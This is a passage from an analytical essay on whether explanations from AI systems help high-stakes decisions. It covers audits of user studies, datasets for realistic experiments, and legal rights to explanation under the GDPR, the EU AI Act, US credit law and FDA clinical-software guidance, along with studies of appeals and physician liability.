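| Suh and colleagues | included a human study | 237 relevant papers whose title or abstract mentioned testing with people | 54% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | claimed a user study | 617 papers at machine learning conferences | 11% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | claimed a user study | explainability papers at ACL 2025 | 19.6% |
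| Ma and colleagues | recruited experts in the field | 13 NLP papers with user evaluations | 23% |

The percentages differ mainly because the audits divide by different groups of papers. Suh and colleagues' 0.7% and 54% both count the same 128 papers, but as shares of different totals. Ma and colleagues' 23% does not show that NLP researchers do better, because it excludes every paper without users, and the systems they reviewed did not necessarily explain anything. The ACL figure comes closest to measuring how often NLP researchers test explanations on people, though it covers one conference in one year.

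Audits that report percentages of all explainability papers include work that was never meant for non-expert users. About 19% of the papers Moshkovitz and colleagues audited mainly studied the internal workings of models, often to advance the science of neural networks. Testing such work on nurses would make no sense. Suh and colleagues accept that explanations used for scientific discovery may not need a user study, though they believe such papers are a small minority.

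The share of studies that measured real decisions by the right people would be lower than any of the shares for user studies at conferences. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues credited with a human study, 13 did not say how many people took part, and several had only two or three experts. Many asked participants little more than whether an explanation seemed explainable, or had them compare it with one that was obviously worse. Ma and colleagues found that only five of their 39 papers had more than 30 participants. Of the 25 papers that quantified how well a system served its purpose, eight reported only users' ratings.

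### Four datasets out of 53

Researchers who want to run a realistic experiment need suitable cases. NLP has a public collection of datasets for developing and testing explanations, and Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues examined 53 of them using four criteria:

- People must want the model's output and act on it. A dataset of common-sense questions fails because nobody needs a computer to tell them what a waiter does after a meal.
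- The inputs must be realistic. One dataset of health claims fails because the model receives a professional fact-checker's report on the same claim, which would not exist for a new claim.
- The task must take people noticeable effort, or they must be bad at it. Judging laptop reviews with an average of 15 words fails.
- Errors must be able to cause more than minor harm.

Thirty datasets met the first two criteria, and 17 of those also met the third. Only six of the 17 involved more than minor harm, and the researchers found problems with the data in two of the six. The remaining four cover medical trial results, the checking of scientific claims, non-disclosure agreements, and Indian court documents. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues used the agreements for their experiment with legal staff.

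They also require a model that is good enough to consult but not so good that it needs no supervision. On the medical trials, their model scored 48.5 out of 100, and they concluded that pairing it with people was not yet justified. On the agreements, their model scored 84.1 on the main categories, compared with 59.6 for the best earlier result. As models improve, a dataset can therefore become suitable and later stop being suitable. The scores date from 2024, so anyone who uses the list today should check how well current models perform on each dataset.

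Some of the criteria depend on judgement. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues estimated effort from the length of the text, and treated anything up to 272 words, about a minute's reading, as easy unless there was evidence that people did badly. A triage note would usually be shorter than that, but missing one word in it could be fatal. The researchers also judged the severity of possible harm themselves. Others applying the same criteria might end up with six or eight datasets, but probably not 30.

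Realistic experiments are possible despite the shortage. Other researchers took radiology cases from a medical journal's quiz and claims from fact-checking websites. But collecting cases adds work, and experiments that each use their own cases are hard to compare.

### Cost, incentives and access

Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest that machine learning researchers avoid user studies partly because they are slow and expensive. This explains the lack of professionals in studies better than the lack of participants in general. Paying 100 crowdworkers $15 an hour for a half-hour experiment would cost $750, which many research groups that train models could easily afford. Paying 100 physicians $150 an hour for a two-hour experiment would cost $30,000.

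Fields also differ in their habits and rewards. Ma and colleagues found that 20 of the 21 papers they reviewed from a leading conference on human-computer interaction evaluated how well the system worked for its intended purpose, compared with 10 of the 18 NLP papers. Such evaluations take similar resources in both fields, so the difference probably reflects what each field expects of a paper. In machine learning, 77% of the papers in Moshkovitz and colleagues' audit mainly proposed a new method. A researcher can show in a few days that a new method beats older ones on an automatic test, whereas a user study takes months and may find no benefit. Moshkovitz and colleagues want reviewers to treat the design of an evaluation as a contribution in its own right, and Suh and colleagues want them to challenge unsupported claims of explainability.

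The hardest part of studying high-stakes decisions is getting access to the people who make them. A computer scientist can recruit crowdworkers in an afternoon but needs an employer's agreement to recruit asylum caseworkers. Ma and colleagues recommend working with organisations that already have the right people, as one team did when it recruited through an online mental health service to test a training tool for counsellors. Such partnerships can create conflicts of interest. The larger Penda study was possible because the clinics took part, but its researchers worked for the clinics and for the company that supplied the model.

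### Whether methods had to come first

Some researchers reply that it was right to develop methods before testing them on people. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues write that NLP researchers wanted methods that worked first. An experiment with a broken method wastes participants' time. Doshi-Velez and Kim also allowed automatic tests for methods that weren't ready to be tested on people. Moshkovitz and colleagues consider a stronger version of the argument, that useful principles may emerge from trial and error, as they did in deep learning, where engineers built successful networks long before anyone could explain why they worked.

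They answer that deep learning had a clear measure of progress. Engineers could check whether a network recognised more images than the last one and discard it if it didn't. Research on explanations has no such measure, and more methods may only add to the confusion. This answers the comparison with deep learning well, but it doesn't prove that new methods are useless.

It has also become hard to argue that the most popular methods are immature. LIME dates from 2016 and SHAP from 2017, and every developer and researcher Dhaini and colleagues interviewed was using at least one of them. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues report a prevailing view that explanation methods have now been shown to be viable and should next be tested with people.

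Researchers can also start testing before they have a finished method. They can write the explanations by hand, as Bansal and colleagues did for some of theirs, and see whether readers make better decisions. If careful explanations by experts don't help, an automatic method that imitates them probably won't either. But Cohen and colleagues found that students did better with a model's comments on every answer option than with an expert's short argument, so a fair test would include several kinds of content before researchers give up on a task.

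A stronger objection is that research is slow. Spitzer and colleagues' experiment with radiologists appeared in 2026 and used a model from early 2024. By the time a careful study is published, developers have often replaced the model, and its successor may make different errors and explain them differently. Experiments with explanations written by people avoid part of this problem, because they measure what readers do with a given kind of information, whichever model later supplies it.

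## Explanations owed to the people affected

Most research on explanations concerns the person who makes the decision. The person affected can't change the outcome herself, so she needs an explanation she can take to someone with the power to change it. Some laws entitle her to one, but they differ in who must explain what to whom.

| Rule | Who must explain | To whom | What |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 (EU) | the organisation responsible for the data | the person an automated decision concerns | how the system used her data to reach the result |
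| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | the organisation using the system | the person the decision affects | the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (US) | the lender | the applicant or borrower | the specific reasons for the refusal |
| exemption for clinical software (US) | the software's developer | the clinician | the basis of each recommendation |

### A phone contract in Vienna

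Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only when a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. Article 15 also entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

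Lawyers long disagreed about whether those words create a right to an explanation. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that they do. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk in an automated assessment. The agency told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score that showed very good credit. The Vienna court handling her case saw clear signs that this account did not match the assessment behind the refusal.

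The CJEU held that CK could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because she could not easily understand either. The complexity of the system does not excuse the organisation from explaining it. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

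The agency had also argued that its method was a trade secret. Under the ruling, a company that makes this argument must show the material to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. The ruling also barred Austria from keeping a general rule that trade secrets override the right of access.

CK still has limited ways to check whether an explanation is true. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had proposed that the agency disclose its formula, the value it gave CK on each factor, and a list of scores it had produced with the same method in the six months before and after hers. She could then have checked the explanation against other cases. The CJEU told the agency to explain how it had reached her actual result, but did not require these disclosures. It left regulators and courts to examine anything secret.

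Few people would pursue a dispute over a phone contract for as long as CK did. An Austrian court first ruled in her favour in October 2019, and more than five years later judges were still deciding what explanation the agency owed her.

The GDPR right is also narrow because it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, while most text models in high-stakes work draft or advise and a person signs. An earlier ruling, from 2023, on the German credit agency SCHUFA broadens it somewhat. As the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains, the judges held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding on a contract. By analogy, a draft decision that officials almost always sign might count as an automated decision too. But an official can read and correct a draft more easily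 than a score, so a court could treat the two differently.

### Article 86 and its uncertain start

The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that others make about them with a system's help. *Article 86*, in the European Commission's current version of the text on the AI Act Service Desk, covers decisions taken "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects, and the person affected must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system (the deployer) must then explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

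Article 86 covers the systems listed in Annex III, which are used in areas such as employment, education, migration, essential services and justice. Most diagnostic software falls under a separate list for regulated products, so a patient generally cannot use Article 86 to ask about it. Article 86 also applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that it may therefore add little to the GDPR in practice. That seems too pessimistic for text models, because a decision can fall outside the GDPR right if a human signs it, but Article 86 would still apply.

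Suppose the hypothetical warehouse worker lived in the EU and a benefits agency there used a tool like Nevada's. Her ruling would contain legal reasons but need not reveal that a model drafted them. Under Article 86, the agency would have to tell her that a model did.

It is uncertain whether anyone can use the right yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments adopted in June, kept 2 August 2026 as the AI Act's general starting date. It postponed three sections of one chapter, which now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so on its face it has applied since August 2026, the date Austria's Sozialministerium (2025) gave consumers before the amendments.

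According to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a deployer could argue that no Annex III system legally has that status yet. The amendments also exempt systems put into service before the postponed rules start, unless their design changes significantly after that. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Read literally, the exemption covers almost every Annex III system in use in December 2026, so Article 86 would be in force but apply to hardly any systems. A court could interpret the text more generously, but deployers will probably contest requests for an explanation made today.

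The scope is also unsettled. In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and it has until August 2027 to issue the final version. Until it does, it is hard to know how regulators will treat a tool that summarises an asylum interview but makes no recommendation.

### Credit and clinical software in the United States

The United States has no general federal right of this kind, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has long required a lender that refuses credit or worsens its terms to tell the customer specifically why. Cooley's *CFPB Mandates Additional Specificity in Adverse Action Communications* (2023) describes how the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, interpreted "specifically". If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops, citing "purchasing history" is too vague. The lender would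 have to name details such as the type of shop, its location or the goods she bought.

With that level of detail, a customer can say that she never went to the shop in question, or ask whether its location stands in for her race. The CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) also states that listing the main factors behind a credit score does not satisfy the duty. A separate law on credit reports also covers employers, landlords and insurers, with different requirements.

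The CFPB has since archived the circular, but the duty remains because it comes from the statute and its regulation. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, in the trade publication National Mortgage Professional, reports that the bureau issued a new circular in May 2026 reminding lenders that they must give accurate reasons even if their model is "uninterpretable".

The American rule on clinical software differs in making explanation a condition of an exemption. A 2016 statute excludes some software that supports clinical decisions from the legal definition of a medical device, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the latest guidance on what qualifies. One condition, which Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces, is that the developer intends the professional to "independently review the basis" of each recommendation and not to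 rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images generally fails another condition, according to the training provider CITI Program.

DocNotes' *Clinical decision support* (2026) summarises the guidance as requiring the software to provide a plain-language explanation of the inputs it used, the sources that support its logic and how the developer built the model. A legal commentary in the National Law Review adds that the software must also give the clinician relevant facts about the patient and identify any unknowns. This rule does not entitle the patient to an explanation. Software that advises patients directly generally remains a regulated device.

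The condition concerns what the developer intends clinicians to be able to do. Experiments with professionals suggest that what they actually do can differ. Physicians who used the dermatology system CORA could review its cited passages, yet they often gave up a right answer when a passage seemed to support a wrong one. According to another commentary in the National Law Review, the FDA will consider time pressure and the degree of automation when it judges whether a clinician can really review the advice. By that standard, a tool for a busy emergency department might not qualify even if it displays every source.

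### Whether a language model could write the explanation

Asking the model for its reasons and sending them on would be risky for credit refusals and decisions under the GDPR, even though it would be the easiest way to meet any of these duties. In both cases, the law requires the reasons that really applied, and models' explanations of their own decisions often omit factors that influenced them. A letter giving "insufficient income" as the reason would be specific and easy to understand, but it would be false if the decision was based on the applicant's postcode.

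The CJEU's suggestion about different data is a better method because the organisation can test it. In the warehouse worker's case, the agency could replace "abandoned her job" on the employer's form with "stopped attending", run the model again and see whether the draft changes. If it does, the agency can tell her that the employer's wording affected the result. The second run would be the evidence for that explanation, even if a model wrote it.

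The method has limits with text. A language model may give different answers to the same file, so the agency would need to run each version several times. Two phrases may matter only in combination, as "no" and "pain" did in the triage note. A case file also contains hundreds of facts, and the agency chooses which to vary, so it could test twenty harmless details and leave out the form.

Article 86 requires an explanation of the model's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The model can't provide the first part, because its role depends on whether the official read the transcript, how long she spent on the draft and what she changed, and only the deployer's records can show that. A model could write the second part. If the official checks the reasons it gives and adopts them, they become her reasons, even if they don't describe how the model arrived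 at its recommendation.

A model's prose would probably not be enough for the clinical exemption either. A fluent argument for a dose gives the clinician nothing to review unless it identifies the guideline and the patient facts that support the dose.

### Fewer appeals

Explanations can make people more willing to accept a decision that goes against them. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release, describes an experiment in which researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. The researchers told one group how the AI worked, told another how it had reached its recommendation, and gave a third no explanation.

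On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. Emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation.

The small difference between those last two figures is revealing. A general account of how the AI works reads the same whether a ruling is right or wrong, yet it produced most of the effect:

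(5.26 − 4.46) ÷ (5.26 − 4.33) = 0.80 ÷ 0.93 ≈ 86%

Learning how a system works can give people a sensible reason to expect good rulings from it, but it doesn't help someone who gets a bad ruling recognize that her case is an exception. The researchers found that feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. People are right to value respect from a court, but a respectful court can still rule wrongly.

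The participants had lost nothing, and stating an intention to appeal is easier than filing one. Even with an explanation, the average intention to appeal stayed above the scale's midpoint.

A fall in appeals can still be good for the people who don't appeal. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) discusses an earlier ruling about police data, in which the EU's judges wrote that people need information to decide "whether there is any point" in going to court. A claimant who learns that she applied two months after the legal deadline can avoid a hopeless appeal.

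We cannot tell this kind of understanding from mere acceptance by the number of appeals alone. In an invented example, 1,000 people lose their cases and 100 of the rulings are wrong.

| Explanation | Wrong rulings appealed | Right rulings appealed | All appeals | Share of appeals that should succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 40 of 100 | 360 of 900 | 400 | 10% |
| reassuring, with no information about the case | 25 of 100 | 225 of 900 | 250 | 10% |
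| shows what the ruling relied on | 70 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 250 | 28% |

Both explanations cut appeals by the same amount. The reassuring one leaves 75 people with wrong rulings they never challenge, up from 60, while the informative one leaves 30. A court could check its own records for this difference. If appeals fall and the same share succeed as before, people are probably giving up more often. If a larger share succeed, the explanations are helping people with wrong rulings appeal. This check works only if appeals usually correct mistakes, which is less likely when the appeal body uses the same tool. The published results of the Dublin experiment do not separate right rulings from wrong ones, so they can't settle the question.

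Research on social media has the same difficulty. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give users reasons when they remove a post. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019), Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert analysed 32 million Reddit posts and found that users who received explanations for removals had lower odds of having later posts removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots. Users may have learned the rules, as intended, or they may have stopped posting things that the rules allow but a moderator might dislike. Removals would fall in either case, and the fall wouldn't show whether the first removal was justified.

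### Doctors who overrule the software

People who challenge an automated decision usually ask for a human to review it. That protects them only if the reviewer is free to disagree with the software, and the law can discourage professionals from doing so. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports on a study in *NEJM AI* that presented mock juries with malpractice cases about radiologists. When AI had flagged an abnormality that the radiologist missed, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient in a brain bleed case and 78.7% in a lung cancer case. Fewer jurors did so when the AI had agreed with the radiologist.

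Radiologists have a legal incentive to follow alarms. They may lose a lawsuit if they overrule a correct one, but they will seldom face a jury for following a false one and ordering a scan that the patient didn't need. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, fears that doctors will order more scans and examinations to protect themselves.

Some of those scans would be worthwhile. Suppose a radiologist disagrees with 100 alarms, five of which are correct. If she follows them all, she finds five bleeds and orders 95 unnecessary scans. This helps patients overall if missing a bleed is more than 19 times as bad as an unnecessary scan, which it may well be. But fear of a lawsuit pushes her to follow the alarm even when the harms are closer to equal.

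The same incentive weakens when the software finds nothing. A radiologist who misses a tumour that the AI also missed is in a better legal position than one who missed it alone. So she has less to lose by accepting an all-clear, although that is when the patient most needs her to keep looking. In the team accuracy formula, such liability would tend to raise agreement rates and lower recovery rates for both false alarms and false reassurance.

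The cases concerned scans, so we can only guess how written reasons would affect a jury. The patient's lawyer could read a model's confidently worded paragraph about a bleed aloud in court. A doctor who foresees this may find it safer to follow the paragraph than to record why she rejected it.

Telling jurors how often the AI was wrong overall had the opposite effect, and fewer of them ruled against the radiologist. Bettelheim also reports that doctors could reduce their legal risk by checking the AI's results twice, if they have the time. The American Medical Association wants laws that protect clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. Such laws would remove the pressure on clinicians to follow the software, but an injured patient would then need someone else to sue. The association has proposed that AI companies carry liability insurance and disclose performance data.

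### The case for a right, and against persuasive explanations

Some defenders of explanations think they are owed whether or not they improve decisions. BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, argues that people who cannot see the reasons for a decision cannot detect errors or discrimination, or use their other rights. It cites the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who observes that people must be able to see errors to use a right to correct them.

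This argument holds even if explanations don't make decisions more accurate. Suppose a benefits agency proved that its officials decide equally well with and without explanations. People it wrongly refused would still need to know why in order to get their money, and even those it rightly refused would have an interest in knowing which rule the state had applied to them. Similarly, few people would accept prison sentences without reasons just because the court is right 99% of the time.

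The objection to these explanations is that the organisation writing them often gains if the person gives up. It chooses the facts and the wording, and a language model can now produce a considerate, persuasive letter for every refusal at almost no cost. In experiments, lay users often accepted wrong answers that came with fluent reasons, and the Dublin participants became less inclined to appeal after reading a general description of the AI. A claimant who gets no reasons at least knows that she has been told nothing, but a persuasive letter may convince her that she has no case.

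The CJEU's reasoning partly answers this objection. The court sees the main purpose of the explanation as letting the person effectively state her position and contest the decision. By that standard, a letter fails if it makes wrongly refused people less likely to contest the refusal, however clear and polite it is. The objection therefore applies more to this kind of explanation than to the right to an explanation. But neither the GDPR nor Article 86 requires organisations to test their explanations on the people who receive them, so such a letter could go out for years before anyone noticed its effect.

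BEUC wants deployers to provide explanations without being asked, and to give prompt reasons when they refuse one. It also wants people to have a clear way to make a formal complaint after receiving an explanation. It argues that an explanation under Article 86 should let people recognise breaches of the law, such as biased data or missing human oversight. The article's wording does not clearly require this, and a deployer is unlikely to volunteer evidence against itself. Regulators who can inspect many cases are better placed to find such breaches.

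A person affected by a decision can check the facts about her own life, which regulators and reviewers often can't. If the warehouse worker's letter says that the ruling relied on the employer's form and that a different account of her absence would have changed the result, she can reply that her manager told her to stay at home and point to her testimony, without needing to understand the model. People standing in for patients also preferred explanations of what would have changed the result. The letter helps the worker less if the tool applied the wrong statute, because she would probably need a lawyer to notice.
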